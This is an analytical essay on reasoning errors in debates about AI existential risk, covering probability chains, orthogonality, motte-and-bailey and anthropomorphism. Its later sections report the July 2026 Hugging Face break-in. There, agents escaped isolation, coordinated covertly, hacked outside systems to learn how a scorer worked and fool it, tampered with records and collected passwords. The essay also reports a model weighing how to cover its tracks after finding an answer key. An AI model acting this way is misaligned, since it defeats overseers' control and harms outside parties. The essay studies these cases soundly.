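The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which gives a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern systems that make plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and surpass the best people at tasks that bring power.

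| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
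| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and warned readers not to rely on it much. Low and high guesses for each premise gave overall probabilities from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

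Nate Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that multiplying the steps' probabilities pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50 per cent, so *n* steps will give roughly 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between these figures, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

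Carlsmith had anticipated this objection and included a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is 4.6 per cent, almost the same as before. This is only weak evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith chose the new figures to be consistent with the old ones. The fact that 5 per cent falls between 1.6 and 12.5 per cent is also only weak evidence for the suspicion, since a sound estimate could easily fall in that range.

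Soares's figures for the three premises are 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which give a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. When he estimated all six premises separately, the product was 69 per cent. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy. The drop is small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5 per cent and Soares's 77 per cent, most of which comes from disagreement about AI. Carlsmith's figure for the last premise, that misaligned systems, once in use, would go on to disempower humanity, is 20 per cent. Replacing only that figure with Soares's 95 would raise Carlsmith's three-premise result to about 22 per cent.

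Soares also shows that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose people will survive until 2070 only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful about it. Multiplying cautious-sounding figures of 50, 75 and 60 per cent gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares offers this as an illustration, not as his own view. Carlsmith replies that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold. For example, a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem.

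Carlsmith replies more broadly that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to multiply the probabilities. A critic who alleges the fallacy therefore has to identify a figure that is too low given the earlier steps, not just point to a long list of premises. Carlsmith says he had considered revising his figure for premise 5, because if power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people may be unable to stop it.

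### Ten weak objections, or ten routes to disaster

Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, makes the opposite kind of calculation. People who predict doom have to be right about everything, he argues, while sceptics have to be right about only one objection. If there are ten objections and each has a 20 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

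so doom is probably wrong even if every objection is weak.

A reader points out in a comment below the essay that the argument also works in reverse. If there are ten ways for AI to kill everyone and each has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance of doom is also 89 per cent. The two results cannot both be right, since they add up to 178 per cent.

One mistake is to treat overlapping items as independent. If the ten objections are really five ideas, each stated twice, the chance that at least one is right falls to 67 per cent, and if they are two ideas, each stated five times, it falls to 36 per cent. The figures for the ten routes to disaster fall in the same way. For instance, a single flaw in computer security might make several of those routes possible, so counting them separately would exaggerate the danger.

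Hanania also lists eight actual objections, with probabilities that he says he made up:

- Greater intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns (25 per cent).
- Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial (30 per cent).
- AI seeks power only if someone programs it to (25 per cent).
- AI is simply benevolent (10 per cent).
- A superintelligence finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around (10 per cent).
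- Superintelligent systems keep one another in check (10 per cent).
- AI research stagnates indefinitely (35 per cent).
- People are fundamentally mistaken about what intelligence is (35 per cent).

The chance that all eight are wrong is about 12 per cent. Hanania multiplies this by 0.6 twice, for the chance that a solution exists and the chance that politics allows it, to get 4 per cent. The 4 per cent is the probability that the danger is real and people can do something about it. On his numbers, the probability of the danger itself is still 12 per cent.

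Hanania admits that the third objection may be part of the second and that the first is close to the last. Merging each pair and keeping the higher figure raises the chance that every objection fails from 12 to about 22 per cent. He expects that splitting the objections further would help the sceptics' case more than merging them would hurt it. But if alignment has a 30 per cent chance of being easy, listing ten ways it could be easy doesn't change that chance unless the list persuades someone that 30 per cent was too low.

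The calculation also assumes that each objection, if true, would prevent a catastrophe. Some would not, since people could be badly mistaken about the nature of intelligence and still build a machine that takes control.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or people could ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do appear, they could have goals that don't lead them to destroy us (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Destruction here also includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy.

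The table shows their examples. The figure for each way of surviving is the chance that it succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
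| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Destruction** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The pessimist thinks destruction 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. The paper describes this as the ratio between their chances of survival, but those differ only by a factor of about three. The paper also considers someone who gives each way of surviving a 5 to 25 per cent chance, and it puts the resulting risk at 24 to 81 per cent. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent.

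Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent must be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep their estimate of the risk below 5 per cent. That arithmetic is correct, but many optimists are that confident, and the arithmetic doesn't show that they are wrong, only what they have to defend.

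The estimate also depends on how many ways of surviving are listed. A fifth way, with a 50 per cent chance of success if the others fail, would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3 per cent. The paper allows for "other survival stories" and mentions several, such as rival AI systems locked in a lasting stalemate. But the ways of surviving may fail together. If alignment has failed because nobody can tell what goals a system has, oversight will probably fail for the same reason. Lowering the moderate optimist's figure for oversight from 50 to 20 per cent raises the risk from about 6 to 10 per cent.

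### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

Some sceptics argue that a long path to catastrophe gives people many chances to leave it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it from several popular sources:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
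2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Steven Pinker applies this to the first checkpoint. If a doomsday computer would be dangerous, he says, "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues stress that an AI system would depend on people for energy and chips until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to kill them and then turn off the computers. He has since warned of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

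Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence might earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, copy itself to many places, or become so embedded in power grids that shutting it down would do great damage. They assume that the system can do all these things before anyone stops it, which is part of what sceptics doubt. But people may be slow to notice what even much weaker systems are doing, as OpenAI was with the July break-in.

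They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it would work only if people recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and agreed not to. New abilities often surprise developers, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading company joined it.

The argument shows that catastrophe is not inevitable, but not that it is unlikely, because people can have an opportunity to prevent it and fail to use it. If five checkpoints each had an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping the danger, at least one would work 97 per cent of the time. If there were also a 20 per cent chance of a race so intense that nobody would stop at any of them, that figure would fall to about 78 per cent, and no number of extra checkpoints could raise it above 80.

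Soares and Carlsmith also disagree mainly about how much people would learn at an early checkpoint. Soares expects few disasters that are large enough to alarm everyone but small enough to survive, and he thinks governments would waste such a warning, as he believes they did after Covid. Carlsmith points to the strong reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters.

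### Checking an estimate

A recent dispute shows how a reader can test a calculation of this kind. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave five ways in which the world might avoid a takeover by misaligned AI. Nobody builds a superintelligence (10 per cent), ordinary training makes it safe (70), better methods make it safe (70), people shut it down after a near miss (60), or it proves unable to disempower humanity (20). The chance that all five fail is

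0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had already replied to that charge, saying each figure is conditional on the earlier ways having failed.

A reader can check the conditional estimates by picturing the world at each stage and asking whether the number still seems right. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, which makes better methods less likely to work. Yet the blogger gives both a 70 per cent chance of working. Failures can also share a cause, since a company too hurried to use better methods may also ignore a near miss. Lowering the third figure to 50 per cent and the fourth to 40 would raise the risk to about 6.5 per cent.

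The next check is whether the calculation leaves out any routes to disaster, and a fair reader will also look for missing ways to survive. The 2.6 per cent covers only misalignment. The blogger gives a separate 8 per cent to people misusing AI, so anyone who quotes 2.6 per cent as the total risk from AI leaves out most of it. Harms adds that people might lose power gradually, without any system attacking them.

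Finally, one can split the same question by year. Harms imagines giving humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. This implies a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over the century, even though the yearly figure sounds cautious. To match the blogger's 2.6 per cent, the yearly figure would have to be about 99.97 per cent, and hardly anyone can tell by intuition which of the two yearly figures is right.

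Soares's example, which sets three conditions for survival, is a more useful comparison. It assumes a 75 per cent chance that alignment is fairly easy, close to the blogger's 70 per cent for ordinary training, yet it implies a 77.5 per cent risk. The main difference is that the blogger thinks any one of several things could save humanity, while Soares's example requires all three conditions to hold. Someone torn between the two estimates should therefore ask what would happen if alignment were easy but people had only five years to prepare.

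## Words that change meaning during the argument

Splitting an argument into steps helps only if its words mean the same thing in each step. Equivocation is using a word in two senses when the argument works only if the word has one. A textbook example is "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark."

You can test for equivocation by replacing the ambiguous word with the same definition in every premise. An example is the argument "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark." If "light" means "weighing little", the second premise becomes "Nothing that weighs little is dark", which is false. If it means "pale", the first premise becomes "Feathers are pale", which is false of crows. Neither definition makes both premises true, so the argument fails.

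Someone commits the motte-and-bailey fallacy when they defend a modest claim under challenge, then return to a bolder one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was open land that people wanted but could hardly defend, and the motte was a strong tower they could retreat to.

The test for a motte-and-bailey also starts with definitions. A reader can write out both claims in full, without any label they share, then check which one the person defends and which one they draw conclusions from. Both claims must come from the same person, since a cautious researcher and a reckless one can be on the same side of a debate without either retreating from anything. Even when one person makes both claims, the charge is hard to prove, and Shackel observes in a later post on Practical Ethics that it is difficult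 to convict people of intellectual dishonesty.

### One sense of "intelligence" or two?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Nick Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis.)

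The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think that premise 1 is about general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do. This includes stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing, as an adult does when letting a child win at chess. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense, but the premises then share no common term.

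Müller and Cannon also test the argument with "intelligence" used in the same sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, and a system that surpasses people at everything should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes doubtful. A chess program is superhumanly good at reaching its goal but has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider world and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can realise this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

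The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. One can check this by using a definition that Müller and Cannon themselves quote, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

1. AI that is far better than people at achieving goals in a wide range of environments is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
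2. Any level of this ability can go with any goals.

Both premises are at least as plausible as before. Chess programs don't refute premise 1, because they can achieve goals in only one environment. A system with the wider ability would take its off switch into account simply because staying on helps it win.

Häggström also explains why such a system might keep a terrible goal. It can consider a thought without accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the answer may be no. If it means "causing suffering", the system could agree and go ahead anyway, because it cares only about Go. Reflection would not necessarily change the goal either. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, and would usually reject it. Häggström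 describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the system changes its goal.

Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, since it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal. A superintelligence might abandon its goal of making paperclips if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and whoever knows them will act on them. Even that would protect people only if the true morality favoured keeping them alive. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a middle possibility to Häggström, in which reflection might lead AI systems towards one of a limited number of goals. Developers would then need to start each system close to a good one.

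The charge of equivocation fails, because one definition works in both premises. Müller and Cannon's question about reflection is still a reason to doubt premise 2, and their best evidence is that people revise their goals. But people usually revise one goal by appealing to something else they care about, such as fairness or their children's future. A system that cared about nothing like that could reflect for a long time without arriving at human values.

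*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to premise 2 on different grounds. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because intelligence and values evolved together, so that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to think some combinations of intelligence and goals are more likely than others, but not much of a reason to expect friendly ones, since tigers' intelligence and values also evolved together and tigers are not friendly to humans.

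Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

### Clever enough to win, too stupid to understand

A related objection is that the case for catastrophe contradicts itself, because it describes an AI clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to understand what people meant. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker ridicules the idea that a system brilliant enough to rewire brains would wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Marc Andreessen has made a similar complaint about the paperclip story.

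The AI researcher Richard Loosemore gave the most careful version in a 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. Its title refers to an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drug that stimulates pleasure, although they beg it not to. Loosemore's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. This AI has overwhelming evidence that it has misread its instructions, including the protests of the people who wrote them.
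2. If it ignores such evidence here, it will also ignore it in the rest of its reasoning.
3. A system that reasons so badly will make too many blunders to overpower anyone.

The AI in the story is therefore either not dangerous or not so foolish.

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, had answered an earlier version of this argument in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He argued that an AI might understand a wish perfectly and have no motive to grant it. Its goals come from its programming or training and may differ from what its makers intended. Similarly, a competent tax lawyer who exploits a loophole often knows exactly what the legislators meant.

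This reply undermines Loosemore's first premise. The protests are evidence of what people wanted, but unless the AI's goal is to do what people wanted, they don't show that it has made a mistake. The charge of contradiction itself relies on an equivocation, because "too stupid to understand" can mean either that a system cannot work out what people meant or merely that it does something else. A system that cannot work out what people meant would probably struggle to defeat them, but the case for catastrophe requires only a system that does something else.

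The charge holds against some stories. If an AI kills everyone because it believes that this is what "end all disease" means, it has seriously misunderstood the instruction, and it is fair to ask how such a system could outwit the world's armies.

Language models have strengthened the sceptics' case in one respect. Bensinger worried that developers would have to settle an AI's goals before it was clever enough to understand them, and that it might resist correction afterwards. Today's models understand ordinary requests very well while developers can still retrain them. Developers can therefore describe the behaviour they want in plain English and use the model's understanding of that description in training, which is much easier than defining human happiness in computer code.

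Some people concluded that a model that imitates a kind assistant will be kind, and so language models had made the paperclip story obsolete. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a reply from the forecast *AI 2027*. Early models only answered questions, but companies wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they began rewarding models for success at coding, hacking and games. This training could give a model goals based on succeeding at its tasks, regardless of what it had learned from people's writing about what they want.

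There is now direct evidence that a model can understand a rule and break it. During one test at Anthropic, a model called Claude Mythos came across the answer key. According to Astral Codex Ten, a tool for reading the model's internal activity showed the model considering how to cover its tracks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that one of the OpenAI agents involved in the July break-in wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then gave its goal as a reason to continue. These cases support Bensinger's distinction between understanding and caring. But other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, so understanding does seem to have affected what some of them did.

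### Motte-and-bailey charges against both camps

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of a motte-and-bailey, in which they switch between a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that an intelligent system could in principle have almost any goal. Bostrom supported it by pointing out that an artificial mind need not care about reputation or loyalty the way members of a social species do. The bold claim is that hostile AI is likely. The essay argues that switching between the two exaggerates the danger and may lead people to give work on AI too high a priority.

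Replacing a term with its definition makes the gap in an argument easy to see. "The orthogonality thesis is true, so AI will almost certainly kill everyone" becomes "An intelligent system could have almost any goal, so AI will almost certainly kill everyone." The premise shows only that dangerous goals are possible, not that they are likely. The argument also needs a premise about which goals training tends to produce, and counting the possible goals does not provide one.

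Someone who claims that advanced AI will have bad goals, and answers every challenge by defending the orthogonality thesis, is committing the motte-and-bailey fallacy. But the thesis can also be used legitimately to answer people who say that any sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good. Yudkowsky and Soares use it this way in their book and give separate reasons to expect bad goals, so they are not committing the fallacy, even if those reasons are weak.

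Sceptics can make the same move by defending "Current systems are limited" and then concluding "There is nothing to worry about." The computer scientist Cal Newport comes close to this in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*. He argues that the July break-in revealed no surprising new ability, that language models are unpredictable but cannot develop malicious intent, and that the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". He concludes that people outside cybersecurity have little to worry about personally.

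Newport states both claims openly and does not retreat from either, so this is not quite a motte-and-bailey. But his conclusion needs a further premise, that unpredictable systems without malicious intent are no threat to the public. A reader commenting on the article rejects that premise, pointing out that an AI can do great damage by pursuing an ordinary goal too narrowly. Newport's own criticism of OpenAI also weakens the conclusion. He describes the company as increasingly reckless as it tries to keep up with its rivals, which is a reason to worry if safety depends on careful companies.

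### What happened at Hugging Face

The most disputed words in the debate describe machines as if they were people. Anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to something that may not have them, can mislead in either direction. The break-in of July 2026 is the best case for studying how.

In May and June, OpenAI was training new research models as agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI, the agents found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store and use it to reach the internet. In early July, their activity caused an outage. Staff rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted their tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

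The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of problems in which an agent has to find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve hidden data. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Agents that got stuck set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

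By then the agents had a way to work out the hidden data without solving the problems. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answer. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

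Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week later. Singal says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, while OpenAI says its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its staff made the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

### "The agents escaped" and "OpenAI secured the test badly"

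People often present these descriptions as rivals. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compares the models to a dog fetching a ball when someone has left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would say it had gone rogue.

Both descriptions can be true, because "the agents escaped" describes what the agents did and "OpenAI secured the test badly" helps explain why they could do it. Showing that the test was badly secured therefore does not refute the claim that the agents escaped.

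There is strong evidence for each. The agents used previously unknown weaknesses to get past controls meant to isolate them, and no human told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It was not running its monitors of the agents' written reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It had also missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

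The practical disagreement is over whether better security would be enough. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tests, which suggests that the setup matters a great deal. But METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems, making such attacks 100 times rarer would still leave 10 attackers, and in July the agents shared whatever they discovered. OpenAI decided to improve both its security and its training.

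The word "rogue" also causes confusion. It can mean that a system has replaced its assigned goal with one of its own, which Buckley denies happened. It can also mean that a system has done something its makers would have forbidden, and the agents clearly did that. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, reserves the word for an AI that has left its developer's servers and is evading human control. Häggström, in *Going rogue*, accepts most of Buckley's factual claims but objects to the reassuring tone of "didn't go rogue". An AI that turned the world into paperclips because somebody had asked for paperclips would not have gone rogue in Buckley's sense either.

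### When human words mislead

The replacement test also works for anthropomorphic language. Readers can replace the human word with a description of what the system did and check whether the argument still holds. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Vivek Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went too far in describing agents as "giddy with excitement" and saying that they "sacrificed themselves".

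"Giddy with excitement" fails the test. Some agents did write excited messages, but a model trained on human writing can produce such messages whether or not it feels anything. "Sacrificed themselves" does better, because some agents deliberately ended their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer worked. That plain description does not suggest heroism, but it keeps the fact that matters for safety, which is that agents gave up their own chance of success to help a group that OpenAI had not authorised.

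Describing the agents in human terms can also exaggerate how hostile they were. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They tried to tamper with records of their work, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer. This incident is not enough evidence to claim that the agents "were plotting against us".

Describing AI systems in human terms can also obscure who is responsible for what they do. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that such terms encourage people to think of AI systems as independent of the institutions that build and deploy them. Readers told only that "the agents decided to attack" may not ask who switched off the monitoring. Avoiding human terms altogether can mislead too. The AI entrepreneur Daniel Hulme told Live Science that only humans have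 intent and models do not. If "intent" means a conscious wish, Hulme may be right. But someone who concludes that only human plans can cause harm is using the word more broadly, to include any process that selects actions because they lead to a result. The agents' written plans fit that broader meaning.

### Mueller's three fallacies

The charge of anthropomorphism is also part of a wider attack on the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Milton Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an illusion that distracts from the real problems of governing digital technology. Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues that the idea rests on three fallacies:

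- Generality: the belief that a machine's intelligence can be unlimited in scope.
- Anthropomorphism: the belief that machines people have built will have their own goals, desires and drive to preserve themselves.
- Omnipotence: the belief that superior calculation brings unlimited power over the physical world.

It is fair to accuse someone of anthropomorphism if they argue that an intelligent machine will fear death or resent taking orders because intelligent people do. Those feelings developed through human evolution, which machines did not go through.

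According to the usual argument about self-preservation, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. This does not depend on the system having feelings about survival. Replacing "wants to survive" with "selects actions that keep it running, because these lead to its goal" does not change the argument. To refute it, a critic has to show that AI systems will not pursue goals persistently enough for this to matter, or that developers can train them to accept being switched off.

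The July break-in provides some evidence on the first point. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them that aim, and explaining it doesn't require a human-like desire, since access was a means to a better score. The incident is much weaker evidence about self-preservation. Astral Codex Ten asks whether the model would have resisted if OpenAI had tried to turn it off during the test, and the events in July don't show whether it would have.

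## Judging the warning by its source, its effects or past false alarms

Many people accept or dismiss warnings about AI based on who gives them, what effect they will have, or how similar warnings turned out, without examining the reasons for them. Judging a claim solely by where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and rejecting an argument because of a fact about the person making it is the ad hominem fallacy. But facts about a source can be evidence, and so can the record of past warnings.

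### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his announcement, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said AI developers sincerely think the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent in a public reply supporting Coxon. Within days the heads of rival companies agreed it was time to slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, although researchers had been giving similar warnings for years.

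Coxon made several claims, and his background matters more to some than to others. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. He also said that researchers saw the danger and carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. His claim about what researchers believe is testimony that readers cannot check for themselves, so it matters whether he was in a position to know and whether he had a reason to mislead them. The claim that AI could kill everyone depends on arguments about goals and control, which anyone can examine, and Coxon's character has no bearing on whether those arguments are sound.

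Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) gives several reasons to distrust Coxon. He had apparently spent less than two months at Anthropic. In 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a philanthropist who funds campaigns for strict AI regulation. Three prominent AI safety advocates reposted the announcement of his resignation within 15 minutes. Townhall admits that none of this necessarily disproves what he said.

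Coxon's short stay at Anthropic is a fair reason to doubt how well he knew his colleagues, but it matters less now that people who still work there have confirmed his account. Hubinger is one of them. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believe AI could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. The scholarship might suggest a bias, but Townhall adds that Moskovitz is an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies Coxon attacked, so it is hard to say which way the connection would bias him. As for the reposts, Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then asked members of the AI safety community for advice. If he and they planned the publicity together, that would help explain why so many people read the announcement, but it would not make it false.

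A better criticism comes from an essay in Prospect, which argues that it is odd for a "junior researcher" to set off a political scramble by repeating claims Nick Bostrom published in 2014. It also criticises journalists for hardly asking why AI developers should count as the experts. This is a good objection to the sudden alarm, because a resignation is not new evidence about how future machines will behave. Anyone who had already weighed the arguments had little reason to change their estimate of the risk. But Coxon's junior position is no reason to think the risk is low, and the essay itself notes that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton shares the concern.

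### When motives matter

If a car dealer says a car has never been in an accident, the dealer's commission is a reason to doubt the claim. If the dealer adds up the car's running costs on paper, the buyer can check the sum, and the commission no longer matters. Many arguments about AI contain both kinds of claim. When a company argues from the results of an unpublished test, outsiders can check the reasoning but have to trust the company about the results.

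Motives also affect which arguments people hear. Someone paid to defend one side might make ten sound points and leave out a dozen sound points against that side. Listeners should look for the missing points, even if everything they have heard is true.

A business motive for warning about AI makes the warning weaker evidence that the speaker is afraid, but it does not make it evidence that the speaker is unafraid, let alone that AI is safe. Suppose there is an even chance that the head of an AI company privately fears a catastrophe, and that someone who does would say so publicly 90 per cent of the time. If someone without this fear would issue a warning only 10 per cent of the time, a warning raises the chance that the fear is real from 50 to 90 per cent. If warnings are good for business, so that someone without the fear would issue one 60 per cent of the time, a warning raises the chance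 only to 60 per cent.

### "Fear sells products" and "the critics are paid"

Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) calls warnings like Coxon's "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A machine that could destroy humanity sounds powerful, so investors may want to own part of it. The computer scientist Wendy Hall also told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since OpenAI and Anthropic were approaching public listings.

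Seymour thinks that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say and that their fears serve the industry anyway. He may well be right, but that does not show that the fears are groundless. Burglary is a real risk even though companies that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of it.

The evidence that the warnings are mere marketing is mixed. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Coxon wrote that his announcement was "not a marketing stunt", but a marketer would say the same. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is harder to explain as advertising. One could reply that even this admission makes the technology sound powerful. But if reassuring and alarming statements both count as marketing, nothing a company says could count against the theory, so someone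 who holds it needs to name a statement that a company interested only in sales would avoid.

Private records would be much better evidence than public statements. ITWeb notes that tobacco companies' internal documents exposed their efforts to weaken public health measures, and that a major fossil fuel producer publicly contradicted its own climate projections. Coxon similarly alleges that AI executives express their fears privately but tone them down for the press. If internal messages confirmed this, they would show that the fear is not just a sales pitch, though the executives could still be wrong about the danger.

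Seymour also has an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. He says a language model has no goals of its own, and "goal" is only our description of the regular output of a piece of engineering. In his view, people who predict catastrophe mistake this description for a real cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. They need to answer this argument, whatever they think of his politics. One answer is that the agents in the July break-in collected passwords because access could help them get a better score, and the passwords were equally useful whether or not we call the score a goal.

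The same standards apply to the claim that industry pays the sceptics. Jensen Huang praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times. Since he runs a company that sells AI chips, his reassurance is weaker evidence than the same words from someone with nothing to gain, but his arguments still need an answer. The claim also doesn't fit every sceptic, since the essays in Prospect and Jacobin are both hostile to the AI industry.

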